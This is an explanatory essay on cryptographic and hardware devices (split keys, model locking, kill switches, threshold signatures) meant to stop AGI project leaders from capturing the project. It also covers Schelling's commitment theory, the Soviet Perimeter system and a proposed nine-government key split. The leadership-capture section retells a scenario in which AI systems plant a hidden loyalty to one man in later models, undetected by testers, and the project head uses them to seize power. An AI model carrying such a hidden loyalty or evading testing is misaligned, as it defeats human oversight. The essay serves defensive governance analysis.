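# Irreversible technical commitment devices for enforcing an AGI project's governance rules

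## What the devices are and what they would control

An irreversible technical commitment device uses cryptography or hardware to hold an organisation to a rule it has set for itself. Any commitment device removes a later option or penalises taking it. Technical devices do this with keys and chips instead of the courts that enforce contracts and statutes. Researchers have proposed them mainly to bind the people who run AGI projects, which are private, national or international bodies that build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do essentially all the economically useful work that people do). No AGI project is publicly known to have built a full device of this kind.

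Suppose the head of an AGI project wants to use its newest model to plan how to win a national election. The project's charter forbids political use, and the board objects when it finds out.

If the charter is only a legal document, the board now has to act on people. It can order the head to stop, tell the engineers to ignore him, dismiss him or go to court. All of this takes time and depends on people complying, including the engineer with the password and the guard who has to turn away a dismissed chief executive. Meanwhile the model can run. A statute would strengthen the board's legal position. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that Congress give the board of a US government project binding authority over decisions such as training new models or widening what an AI system may do. Such a law would settle who is in the right, but it would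 not by itself stop the model from running.

With a technical lock, the model is stored on the project's servers as an encrypted file, and board members hold pieces of the key. If the project's head orders an engineer to load the model without the board's consent, the engineer cannot decrypt it, whether they are loyal to the head or to the charter. The board can block the order by withholding its pieces of the key.

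Once someone has unlocked the file to run the model for a permitted purpose, the same copy that answers a chemist's questions can also answer a campaign manager's. Cryptography can check that the right people have signed, but not what the head of the project intends to do next. So before a lock can enforce a rule about purposes, someone has to translate it into a rule about a detectable act, such as loading a model onto a new set of computers. The translated rule may leave out much of what the charter was meant to achieve.

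### Weights, compute and approvals

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run it. They are an obvious thing to lock because they are a file. The project encrypts the file and puts the key out of any one person's reach. It might store the key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that holds keys and uses them without revealing them. Or it might divide the key among n key holders (people or bodies that each have a key or a share of one) under a threshold scheme (t-of-n), which requires at least t of them to act together.

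*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a variant called model locking. The chips encrypt the weights during training, so researchers can train and test the model, but nobody can use it outside authorised environments until an oversight body grants a key. The paper concedes that this does not prevent misuse inside the project once training is over. The election plan is an example of such misuse, because the head wants to use the model without moving it out of the project.

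Encryption also doesn't protect a model's weights while the model is running, because the computer has to decrypt them first. On an ordinary server, an administrator could then copy them out of memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that shields code and data even from the machine's owner, reduces this risk, though how much is open to doubt. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 hardware mechanisms, points to the repeated breaches of Intel's SGX, an early and widely studied TEE. Ansari adds that the TEEs then available on AI chips did not support work spread over many chips, while the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands.

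A cruder option is to control compute, the chips and data centres that train and run models. A chip might need a new cryptographic licence periodically to keep working, or a data centre might have a kill switch that outsiders can access. An unlocked copy of the weights would then be of little use to the head of the project, since he would have nothing to run it on. But these controls would stop permitted work along with forbidden work, and they would affect only the chips that have them. Ansari classes off-switches built into chips as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes.

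Finally, the devices could control the approval of particular actions, such as starting a training run or releasing a model. The oldest method is the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to approve or perform an action. Several authors have proposed a larger version for AI, in which a big training run starts only after every required party has signed for it cryptographically. Ansari rates that idea "speculative", the lowest of four grades, and reports that no prototype exists. Nobody has settled who should sign, how to manage the keys, or what happens if a signatory does not respond.

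Approvals are also weak if ordinary software on the project's own servers checks the signatures, because whoever administers the servers can edit that software. A board vote recorded in the minutes is only a legal rule. To count as a technical device, an approval requirement has to depend on either a key needed to decrypt the weights or a chip that will not start without the signatures.

At least one proposal covers all three targets. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from a research organisation, proposes splitting the encrypted weights among the founding governments ("if technically feasible"), giving each government's leaders access to kill switches in the data centres, and requiring two-thirds agreement for major decisions such as deployment.

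### How hard it is to go back

The word "irreversible" covers arrangements of very different strength, and a good many proposals are weaker than it suggests.

Some arrangements are hard to undo but not irreversible. A project might build logging and review into every tool its researchers use. The leadership could remove them, but doing so would take work and people would notice. These obstacles can still matter, particularly with a leader who would break the rules only if it were easy.

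Other arrangements can be undone only with somebody else's consent. Split keys are one example, since the holders can agree to open the weights or to change the rule. This shares control only if the holders are independent. A head who appoints the key holders, pays them and can replace them has sole control in practice. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues on similar grounds that no single government, vendor or regulator should have sole authority over the enforcement of rules built into hardware. It also proposes sunset clauses, under which a rule binds for a set period and then lapses unless the responsible bodies renew it.

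Some steps are irreversible. If a project destroys the only copy of a key, no vote can restore it. Ansari describes chip designs that would respond to physical tampering by blowing microscopic fuses, permanently disabling the chip. Even these steps permanently change only one object. The owner of a disabled chip can buy another, and a project that has lost a model can train a new one if it still has the data, code and computers.

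Not all proposers want the strongest version. Forethought's plan for an international project aims, among other things, to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, and its draft treaty sets up only an interim arrangement. Bargaining and deterrence theory provides arguments for giving up an option altogether, but these have to be weighed against the fact that the people who write the first rules for AGI will get some of them wrong.

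### Leadership capture

Most of these devices guard against leadership capture, in which the people at the top of a project take control of it against its own rules. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives the fullest account of how this might happen. The report is about a small group or a single person seizing a whole state, but several of the routes it describes begin inside an AI project.

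The report starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders. The possibility that these people will refuse limits what anyone can demand of them. This limit has never been complete. The report cites a 1981 coup in Ghana that took ten soldiers and a 1967 coup in Dahomey, now Benin, that took 60. Small groups like these succeed when everyone else stands aside, but their leaders still have to find willing soldiers and expect that others will not step in.

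AI could remove that need. If a project's leaders replace their engineers with AI systems that follow the leaders' instructions, they also replace the people who might have refused, resigned or gone to the press. Forethought warns that the leaders could then have those systems build hidden loyalties into the next generation of models without human involvement. They could also keep the strongest capabilities to themselves, and a chief executive who asks for unmonitored access can always say it is for productivity.

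The report illustrates this with an invented case. In 2030 the US government puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge of a central AGI project and gives him very broad authority. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them plant a secret loyalty to himself in every later system. Outside testers cannot find it because his project is ahead of everyone else's. The military deploys the systems, and when the President moves towards a conflict that Reeves opposes, combat robots surround the White House.

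In the story, Reeves had to train new models and hand them to the military, and a device that required outside signatures could have stopped him at both points. But the models had passed every test, and key holders who cannot tell a sound model from a compromised one will probably sign. Given the authority he started with, his early moves may also have broken no written rule, in which case a device that enforces only written rules would not have stopped them.

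Two news reports from 2026 bear on how close Anthropic is to being a project that no longer needs most of its staff. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that Anthropic's model Claude was writing four fifths of the company's code, and that human review had become the constraint on its pace. By September, Anthropic was saying that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. These figures measure Claude's share of the work, and a company can hand over most of its coding while still employing plenty of people who could object. But they do suggest that the leadership depends less and less on those people, and that anyone whose job is to check and approve work is already under pressure to go faster.

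One response is to train the AI itself to refuse. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse its help even when the request comes from Anthropic. This directly addresses the problem Forethought describes. As a commitment device, it is merely costly to reverse, since the company could train a version without the refusal. Forethought warns more generally that leaders with automated researchers could have them produce models that lack the usual guardrails.

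That is why the coup report also calls for security that holds against a project's own senior executives. This is unusual, since companies mostly design their security to protect the leadership from everyone else. The report acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes on the way to seizing power. But it argues that some can't be removed without another party's agreement, which is the basic case for commitment devices. It also argues that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who won't try unless they already have an opening, which is a reasonable guess about their character.

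### Four questions for every case

A phrase like "multi-party control" tends to leave out the details that determine whether a device would have held in the Reeves story or would stop the election plan. Four questions reveal these details, and they apply equally to a missile, a bank of cryptocurrency or an AI model.

Devices differ in whom they bind. A lock whose keys are held by the board constrains the head of the project but not the board, so it doesn't protect against misconduct by the board itself. Some devices bind everyone, including the people who built them.

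Key holders may collude to get around a device, or give in to threats. Forethought notes that even where one person has to review another's code, the two might conspire. Less dramatic routes matter at least as much: the technician who services the hardware, the vendor who can push an update, or the emergency procedure that someone added for good reasons and nobody monitors.

A lock on one model's weights does little to constrain a leader who has the staff, data and chips to train another model, or who copied the weights before they were locked. Forethought's international plan tries to deal with this through a treaty in which member states ban frontier training outside the project, but the technical device then depends on a legal rule again.

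A device fails closed if it stops the project when an approval is missing, and fails open if it lets the project continue. If it fails closed, a single key holder who doesn't respond because they are ill, upset, or in a country whose government has just fallen can halt the project, perhaps during an emergency. If it fails open after a week without a response, the head of the project can bypass the approval requirement by making sure that nobody answers for a week.

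A device can also work as designed but enforce a locked-in error, which is a mistake in a rule or its code that the device prevents anyone from correcting. Such errors can occur even when the rules are drafted well. Ansari gives an example from TEEs, where the cryptographic method is built into the chip. If that method later turns out to be unsafe, no software update will fix it, and the owner has to replace the hardware.

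## Why giving up options can help: Schelling and the Soviet Perimeter system

A locked rule may turn out to be wrong, so anyone who wants to lock one has to explain why the power to change it isn't worth keeping. The usual explanation goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who showed in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that an extra option can hurt its owner when other people know about it and plan around it, even though the owner is free to ignore it.

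Schelling's main example is the sale of a house. The seller knows the buyer would pay up to $20,000, so he has no reason to believe the buyer's statement that he will stop at $16,000. Suppose the buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him, so the seller accepts $16,000 rather than lose the sale.

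### Burning bridges and handing over the decision

A more drastic method is to remove the option of giving in, as armies once did by burning the bridges behind them. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) calculates the benefit in a simple crisis between two states. Each can escalate or hold back. If both escalate, each loses 5. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If neither does, nothing changes. In the equilibrium that Slantchev finds most realistic, each state escalates one time in five and has an expected payoff of −0.2. Suppose one state visibly destroys its means of holding back before the crisis starts. Its rival then knows it will lose 5 if it escalates but only 1 if it holds back, so it holds back, and the first state gets 1 instead of −0.2.

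A person can also hand the decision to someone less tempted to give in. Schelling's house buyer might be an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and can't meet again for months, so he couldn't pay more however well the seller argued. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which reprints the essay, Schelling mentions proposals to share nuclear weapons with whichever allies were most resolved to use them, because an enemy would find their threat more believable. An AGI project could give its keys to people who would gain nothing from a breach of the charter. But as Slantchev points out, the other side may not believe that the agent is independent.

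Whatever the method, the other side has to see and understand the commitment. Otherwise, Schelling wrote, it is a "needless surrender of flexibility". The commitment also has to be hard to undo. The bet on the house is weak in this respect because the person who took it receives nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer him a small sum to cancel it, and then the haggling starts again. Schelling's remedy was to bet with several people, so that getting them all to cancel would be impractical. A threshold scheme also relies on the difficulty of bringing several people together.

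Commitments can also conflict. If the seller had already sworn to accept no less than $19,000 when he heard of the buyer's bet, there is no sale, although both would have preferred one. Two governments that each lock in their own conditions for releasing a model could end up in the same position.

### Threats, promises and a two-stage game

The house buyer and the state that burned its bridge both use a commitment to gain at another party's expense. An AGI project's charter is mainly a promise, and a commitment that backs a promise can leave everyone better off.

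A threat is a pledge to harm someone who acts against one's wishes, and a promise is a pledge to benefit someone who cooperates. Slantchev notes that a threat is a burden to its maker when it fails, whereas a promise is a burden when it works. By the time the promise falls due, the other party has already cooperated, and the person who made it may do better by breaking it. Schelling's example is a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise not to go to the police, but neither of them can find a way to make that promise binding. Schelling makes the same point about companies, whose "right" to be sued sounds like a disadvantage but helps them borrow money, because it makes their promise to repay binding.

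A small game with invented payoffs shows how this applies to a project. Partners first decide whether to contribute money, chips and staff. Once the project has built its AI, the leader decides whether to obey the charter or defect and take control.

| Outcome | Partners | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Partners stay out | 0 | 0 |
| Partners join, leader obeys | 4 | 4 |
| Partners join, leader defects | −5 | 8 |

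We can solve a game like this by working backward from the last move. If the partners have joined, the leader gets 8 by defecting and 4 by obeying, so he defects. The partners can predict this, so they expect −5 from joining and stay out, and everyone gets 0. Both sides would prefer to get 4 each, but a sincere promise from the leader to obey doesn't help, because a leader who planned to defect would make the same promise.

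If a device takes away the option to defect, the leader can only obey. The partners then join because they expect 4 from joining. The leader gets 4 instead of 0, so he gains from losing the option even if he would have used it.

An imperfect device can still persuade the partners to join. Suppose the leader will always try to defect, the device stops him with probability e, and a failed attempt leaves the project running under its charter. The partners' expected payoff from joining is then 4e − 5(1 − e), which is positive when e is greater than 5/9, or about 56%. The partners have to rely on their own estimate of e, so a device they can't inspect won't persuade them to join, however well it works.

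Schelling described another way to build trust when no binding promise is available: splitting the exchange into small steps. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to charity on condition that the other does, they can pay in instalments, so that neither risks more than one instalment at a time. This works as long as future cooperation is worth more than cheating now. It suits AGI projects poorly, because a leader who has taken control of a very capable system may never need his partners again.

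The distinction between threats and promises also affects how irreversible the device should be. A threat fails if its target can cancel it, which is why Schelling's buyer bets with a third party and not with the seller. But the people protected by a promise can safely hold the power to release the person who made it. So if the charter is a promise to the partners, they can hold the keys, and a lock that nobody can open is stronger than the promise requires. This arrangement leaves out anyone who isn't a partner, so the partners and the leader might agree to drop a rule that protects the general public.

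### The doomsday device

Nuclear deterrence depends on a threat that nobody would want to carry out. Retaliation won't bring back destroyed cities, so a rival might gamble that the country's leaders would hesitate. That gamble would have some basis. In an account carried by History News Network, a Soviet general recalled that Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when his staff asked him to push a button, and checked with his defence minister that it was only an exercise.

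A doomsday device would remove the hesitation by having a machine retaliate automatically when sensors detect an attack, with no way for anyone to call it off. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) made the idea famous, and *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) recounts that Kubrick took Schelling on as an adviser. In the film, the Soviet Union's machine fails to deter the Americans because they haven't yet been told about it.

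Slantchev objects that the sensors can't be perfect. If they are sensitive enough to catch a real attack, something innocent, such as a satellite falling back into the atmosphere, will sometimes set them off. A false alarm that would only frighten a human in charge would lead a fully automatic system to start a war.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Perimeter system, which many writers call the Dead Hand, is the nearest thing to a real doomsday device. It was a backup for sending launch orders after an attack had cut the ordinary links between the leadership and its missiles. Command rockets would fly over the missile fields and radio the launch order directly to the silos.

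In peacetime the system could not do this. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order until the top leadership sent a "preliminary command". Leaders who suspected an attack could send it without starting a war, because it only opened the channels for a later order. It also authorised at least one reserve command post to give that order itself, but only after the post had confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

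The Soviet military tested the whole chain on 13 November 1984. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reconstructs the test from interviews with Russians who had designed and run the system. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent an activation message to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station passed a launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18, a large intercontinental missile, which then launched from its silo towards a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

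Accounts differ on how much Perimeter left to people. Blair describes devices that registered nuclear explosions and a break in communications with the General Staff, and a small team that carried out "certain mechanical procedures" while everything else ran automatically. The Moscow Times (2020) repeated reports that Perimeter would trigger launches automatically. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), the authority instead lay with one man in a hidden bunker with a launch button. RAND, an American research organisation, calls the system automated, but by this it means a launch without oversight or live commands from the national leadership, so a crew could still have made the decision.

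The best evidence that Perimeter was not fully automated comes from Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer who said in a 1993 interview that he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) printed the interviewer's notes. Surikov said that the director of his institute and the Communist Party secretary for military industry approved the design, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it on a trusted general's advice and it was "never realized". Podvig reaches a similar conclusion from Soviet documents, which show that officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s but that it never had enough support to go into operation. He adds that outsiders do not know how much freedom the crew had. Reiter also concludes that Perimeter did not give computers the ability to start a nuclear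 war. So a person could probably have decided not to launch, though the evidence consists largely of interviews and incomplete records.

Perimeter does badly on Schelling's conditions. American intelligence tracked both missiles in the 1984 test but saw nothing remarkable, so it observed the commitment without understanding it. Podvig writes that the Soviet government never tried to explain its command procedures to the United States. An American planner who believed that a surprise attack on Moscow would paralyse the Soviet arsenal could not have taken Perimeter into account, because he had never heard of it. Some Soviet officials apparently saw this problem, since the automatic mode they discussed would have included a warning to the adversary that it was on. The Americans might not have believed the warning, given that the Soviet Union's 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first was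 met with scepticism.

Perimeter kept an option open by giving survivors a way to retaliate, whereas burning a bridge removes an option. This may have been useful because it reduced the pressure to launch early. Podvig argues that Soviet leaders were confident that some missiles would survive and receive their orders, so they were under little pressure to "use them or lose them" and could wait for actual explosions before responding. It didn't matter for this purpose that the Americans didn't know about the backup, because only Soviet leaders needed to know.

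### Binding one's own successors

In the 1970s Schelling turned from studying rivals to studying self-control. He came to treat a person as two selves in conflict, one of which tries to restrict what the other can do later (Fontaine 2024, *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*). Founders who lock an AGI project's charter similarly restrict what its future leaders can do, though the founders and those leaders may be different people.

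Secrecy matters less when the device blocks an action. A time lock on a bank vault stops a thief whether or not he knows about it. Publicizing the device can still help. Schelling cites trucks with signs saying that the driver can't control the alarm and lock, which protect the driver because there is no point in threatening him. There would likewise be no point in threatening a project head who could not release the model weights alone. A device that works by punishing a breach can deter a leader only if he knows about the punishment.

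An insider is also harder to restrain than a rival state, which can't send its own technicians to tamper with the other side's missiles. A project's leader has his own staff, access to the building and perhaps several years to find a way round the device. He may also come to know much more than the founders did, which makes it more likely that the rule is out of date and easier for him to argue that it is.

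Reiter's book gives reason for caution about commitment devices in general. He argues that, despite Schelling's influence, states since 1945 have almost never given up their freedom to make decisions about war, because being dragged into the wrong war would be too harmful. Even their alliance treaties contain flexible language that lets them stay out. Reiter does not extend this argument to constitutions, where he expects people to weigh credibility against flexibility and sometimes choose credibility. A charter for an AGI project resembles a constitution, but being unable to act in an emergency might do harm closer to that of war.

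### A device that destroys the weights

Suppose a project installs a device that erases its model weights if anyone breaches the charter. This could deter a leader who wants to take control of the model, because his breach would destroy it. But it would do little against a leader who has a hidden copy or the means to train a replacement. It would also help anyone who wants the project to fail, such as a rival government or an angry employee, who would only have to stage a breach to erase the weights.

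If people have to order the destruction, the leader may break the rules anyway, expecting them not to go through with it. Schelling observed that once a threat has failed to deter, both sides have an interest in getting out of it. The board would have to destroy a model worth billions while the leader was offering to negotiate. Making the device automatic solves this, but then it can respond only to an act it can detect. Schelling similarly advised tying threats to detectable acts, for instance by penalising people for carrying weapons rather than for using them. If the device is triggered by loading the weights onto unapproved computers, an engineer moving the model out of a flooding data centre would trigger it too.

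In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one centre obeyed, because the staff at all the others recognised the mistake. An automatic eraser would have no staff to recognise a false order, so a similar fault could set it off.

The damage from an accident depends mostly on backups. Without one, the project loses the model and has to pay for the training run again, and everyone who relied on the model goes without it in the meantime. A backup beyond the device's reach would limit the damage, but it would also give the leader something to steal, so the deterrent is strongest when an accident would do the most harm. A lock avoids much of this problem because it denies the leader the model while it holds, and the key holders can reopen it if it closes by mistake. Data-centre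 kill switches, which can leave the weights intact, are also less drastic than erasure.

### A break-even rule

Whether to lock a rule at all comes down to a comparison of two expected losses. Let p be the chance that someone tries to capture the project and would succeed without the device, e the chance that the device stops them, and C the loss from a capture. Let q be the chance that the rule blocks an action the project needs to take, and E the loss when that happens. Without the device, the expected loss is p × C. With it, the expected loss is p × (1 − e) × C from captures that still succeed, plus q × E from blocked actions. The device lowers the total when

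p × e × C > q × E.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that p is 5%, e is 50% and C is 100, so the left side is 2.5. If q is 20% and E is 10, the right side is 2 and the project should lock the rule. If E is 15, the right side is 3 and the project should not lock it. The break-even point is an E of 12.5, so two people who agree on everything else could reach opposite conclusions because they differ slightly on how bad it would be to block an emergency action. Nobody has good data for any of the five quantities. Someone who mainly fears the project's leaders will tend to choose a high p, and someone who mainly fears falling behind a rival a high E.

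The rule needs adjusting for particular devices. For an eraser, the right side must also include the expected loss from accidents. With E at 10, a 2% chance of an accidental erasure that causes a loss of 30 would add 0.6, bringing the right side to 2.6, and the device would no longer be worth having. A credible lock may attract partners who would otherwise have stayed out, as in the two-stage game, and the left side should include that benefit.

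Both p and q grow the longer a rule stays in force, but q may grow faster, because the founders wrote the rule for conditions they knew and those conditions will change. This is an argument for sunset clauses.

An emergency override would lower E, since the key holders could lift the rule in an emergency. It would probably lower e too, because the leader could try to persuade or frighten them into using it. Suppose an override cuts E from 15, where the lock isn't worth having, to 10, and reduces e from 50% to 45%. The left side is then 2.25 and the right side is 2, so the override makes the lock worthwhile. If the key holders are so easily swayed that e falls to 35%, the left side drops to 1.75 and the project is better off without the lock.

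## A proposal to split an AGI's weights among nine governments

In January 2026 Forethought proposed "Intelsat for AGI", an international project in which nine governments would build AGI together. It is named after the intergovernmental body that began running communications satellites in the 1960s. Each government would hold a part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the nine agreed. The United States would host half of the project's computers, and the split is meant to guard against it taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

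Five of the founders would be the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which have companies essential to the chip industry. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later.

Votes would follow investment. The United States would have 52%, the eight other founders 15% between them, and countries that keep to the project's rules 10%. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%, though companies among them would get no vote. The United States could therefore decide most questions alone, but major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need both two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

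Forethought leaves open whether splitting the weights is technically feasible. A footnote in the newsletter edition of its note, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests using "Shamir's Secret Sharing or a similar method". To avoid locking in major decisions, Forethought's draft treaty would replace the initial arrangements with permanent ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The note's author expects many of the specifics to be wrong and has grown more hesitant about the whole idea since first writing it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

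### How to split a secret

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) opens with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them, but no five, can open the cabinet. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks and 252 keys each. Nine governments with the same threshold of six would need 126 locks and 56 keys each. Shamir, a cryptographer then at MIT, proposed giving each participant a point on a curve instead of a set of keys.

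The simplest case, a 2-of-3 scheme, uses a straight line. A dealer hides the secret as the line's height at x = 0 and gives each of three people a different point on the line. It takes two points to determine a line, so any two people can recover the secret but one alone can't.

1. The dealer picks a prime number larger than the secret, here 17. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17, much as a clock keeps only the remainder after dividing by 12, so 19 becomes 2.
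2. The secret is 5. The dealer picks a random slope, 7, which gives the line f(x) = 5 + 7x.
3. The first person gets f(1) = 12. The second gets f(2) = 19, which becomes 2, and the third gets f(3) = 26, which becomes 9. The dealer then destroys the slope and the secret.
4. To recover the secret, two people combine their shares. A line rises by the same amount at every step, so its value at 0 is twice its value at 1, minus its value at 2. The first two people compute 2 × 12 − 2 = 22, which becomes 5.

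The second and third people can do it too, with a slightly different formula: 3 × 2 − 2 × 9 = −12, and adding 17 gives 5 again.

One share on its own reveals nothing about the secret. The first person knows that the line passes through 12 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 12, and if the secret were 1, the slope would be 11. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely. This depends on using remainders, because in ordinary arithmetic with positive slopes, a share of 12 would rule out every secret above 12.

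A 6-of-9 scheme works the same way but uses a polynomial of degree five, a curve that takes six points to determine. Someone with five shares can't rule out any possible value of the secret. More computing power wouldn't help, because the five shares contain no information about the secret.

Shamir also showed how to replace the shares without changing the secret. The dealer draws a new random curve through the same point at x = 0 and hands out new points, so a share stolen last year can't be combined with one stolen this year. But six of the old shares together still give the secret. If nine governments refreshed their shares, at least four would have to destroy their old ones to prevent this, and the others would have no way to check that they had.

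The dealer is another weak point, because whoever draws the curve knows the secret. If an American contractor generated the key in an American data centre, it might keep a copy and so be able to bypass the split. Brandão, Davidson and colleagues (2019), in *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe ways for the holders to generate a key jointly so that it never exists in one place. They also point out that in the basic scheme a single wrong share produces a wrong secret, so a government could pretend to cooperate but hand over a false number. More elaborate versions let the holders check one another's contributions.

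### Splitting the key instead of the file

Forethought writes of distributing "parts" of the encrypted weights, which seems to mean that each government would store a ninth of the file. That would be a poor design, since losing any one part would damage the model. Applying Shamir's method to the whole file would solve this but would be cumbersome, because each share is about as large as the secret. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so each government would have to store a two-terabyte share and send it whenever the project wanted to load the model.

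The usual approach is to encrypt the file with a short key and split only the key. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so each share would fit on a slip of paper. Each government could keep a full copy of the encrypted file, which is useless without the key, so no member could destroy the model by deleting its copy.

The drawback is that somebody has to reassemble the key to use it. Shamir imagined a device that would read three executives' cards, build a temporary copy of the key, sign a company cheque and erase the copy, but the executives have to trust the device to do this. A machine that rebuilt the nine governments' key could keep it, and whoever controlled that machine would never need the other members again.

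Threshold cryptography avoids this step. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) defines a threshold scheme as one in which several parties jointly carry out a cryptographic operation without combining the key in any single place. In the 2-of-3 example, suppose that a locked file comes with a public number c and opens for anyone who can compute c⁵, where 5 is the secret, and that the powers of c repeat every 17 steps. The first person, whose share is 12, computes c¹², and the second, whose share is 2, computes c². They send in only these results. Anyone can then square the first and divide by the second to get c²⁴ ÷ c² = c²², which equals c⁵ because the powers repeat. The file opens without anyone rebuilding the secret or revealing a share. With numbers of realistic size, there is no known practical way for an ordinary computer to work back from c¹²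 to 12.

The governments could lock each model separately under one shared key, so that opening one would not open another. Signing similarly covers one training run at a time, so six governments that sign for one run would have to sign again for the next. Each holder uses its share to produce a partial signature, and a computer combines enough of these into a single signature that looks like any other.

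The mathematics of these schemes is less settled than that of Shamir's original method. According to *Thresholding Post-Quantum Signatures* (2026), several older signature methods have efficient threshold versions, but few exist for the newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers, and those are often less practical. *TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) presents one for the US government's post-quantum standard that can serve any number of holders. Its fully distributed version needs at least 2t − 1 holders for a threshold of t, so a threshold of six would require eleven governments. With nine, the founders would have to lower the threshold to five, choose another scheme, or use the version that relies on a TEE, which would again require them all to trust one machine. NIST is collecting candidate schemes as a basis for future recommendations. By November 2026 it had received 60 preliminary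 write-ups but had not set deadlines for the full submissions.

### Six of nine

Under a 6-of-9 rule, any four members can block a decision by withholding their shares, since only five are left. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could therefore block a decision together. The five English-speaking members, acting as a bloc, would need only one of those four to join them. The United States would need five partners.

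The rule also works against the United States, as its negotiators would probably notice. The eight other founders hold more than enough shares to unlock the weights without it, and they could run the model on the half of the project's computers that are outside the United States. The voting rule gives the United States a legal veto over this, because all the other voters together have at most 48% of the votes and two-thirds are needed, but the lock doesn't enforce that veto.

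One remedy, from Shamir's paper, is to give important people more shares. In his example, a company president gets three, a vice-president two and an ordinary executive one. For the nine governments, the project could create twelve shares, give four to the United States and one to each of the others, and require nine to unlock. The United States and any five partners would then have enough shares, while the other eight governments together would have only eight. This matches the voting rule better, but it also lets the United States lock everyone else out.

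The legal rule may be weaker than it looks. Forethought's summary requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the vote. The United States could reach that with the support of later investors and no other founder. It could even pass major decisions alone, with 52 of 77 shares (67.5%), if companies bought the whole 23% set aside for later investors and the project counted only shares that carry votes. The draft doesn't specify whether to count this way. If the treaty kept this wording, the split key would be the allies' main protection against a decision to deploy.

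A threshold below nine also helps when members don't respond or have lost their shares. Suppose each member is unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the rest. The chance that at least six are available is the sum of the chances of exactly six, seven, eight and nine:

84 × 0.9⁶ × 0.1³ + 36 × 0.9⁷ × 0.1² + 9 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1 + 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.992.

The project could assemble a quorum 99.2% of the time and would be unable to act for about three days a year. If all nine governments had to take part, it could assemble a quorum only 39% of the time. With the weighted shares, it could do so just under 90% of the time, because every quorum would need the United States.

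### Pressure on allies

These figures assume that the members of the alliance are independent of one another, which they are not. A cyberattack, or a flaw in the software they all use to store their shares, could put several members out of action on the same day.

The assumption matters even more for the threat that the lock is supposed to stop. Imagine that the United States demands the shares, and that each ally, considered alone, has a 20% chance of giving in. If the eight decisions were unrelated, at least five allies would give in only about 1% of the time. But most of these countries rely on the United States for their defence, and they would all weigh the same threat and watch what the others did. In the extreme case, they all hold out or all give in, and the chance of failure is 20%. Going from two key holders to nine adds little protection if the United States can pressure most of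 them at once.

The allies could also put pressure on the United States. Forethought lists threats they could make to get it to join in the first place, including refusing to supply the machines that make advanced chips. They could still make these threats in response to a demand for their shares. A government could also make its share hard to surrender quickly, for example by dividing it again among its parliament, courts and ministers. Any such step would slow that government's response in a real emergency, so its chance of being unavailable would be higher than 10%.

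### Kill switches in the data centres

Forethought would also spread the data centres across the founding countries, but it doesn't specify whether one member could use their kill switches alone.

If any one member could trigger a shutdown alone, false alarms would add up. Suppose each member has a 1% chance per year of triggering a shutdown wrongly, through a technical fault, a misread report or a stolen credential. With nine members, the chance of at least one false shutdown in a year would be 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6%, which is roughly one every twelve years. Requiring two members to act would make accidental shutdowns very rare, but an ally that discovered an American breach would have to persuade another member before anything happened.

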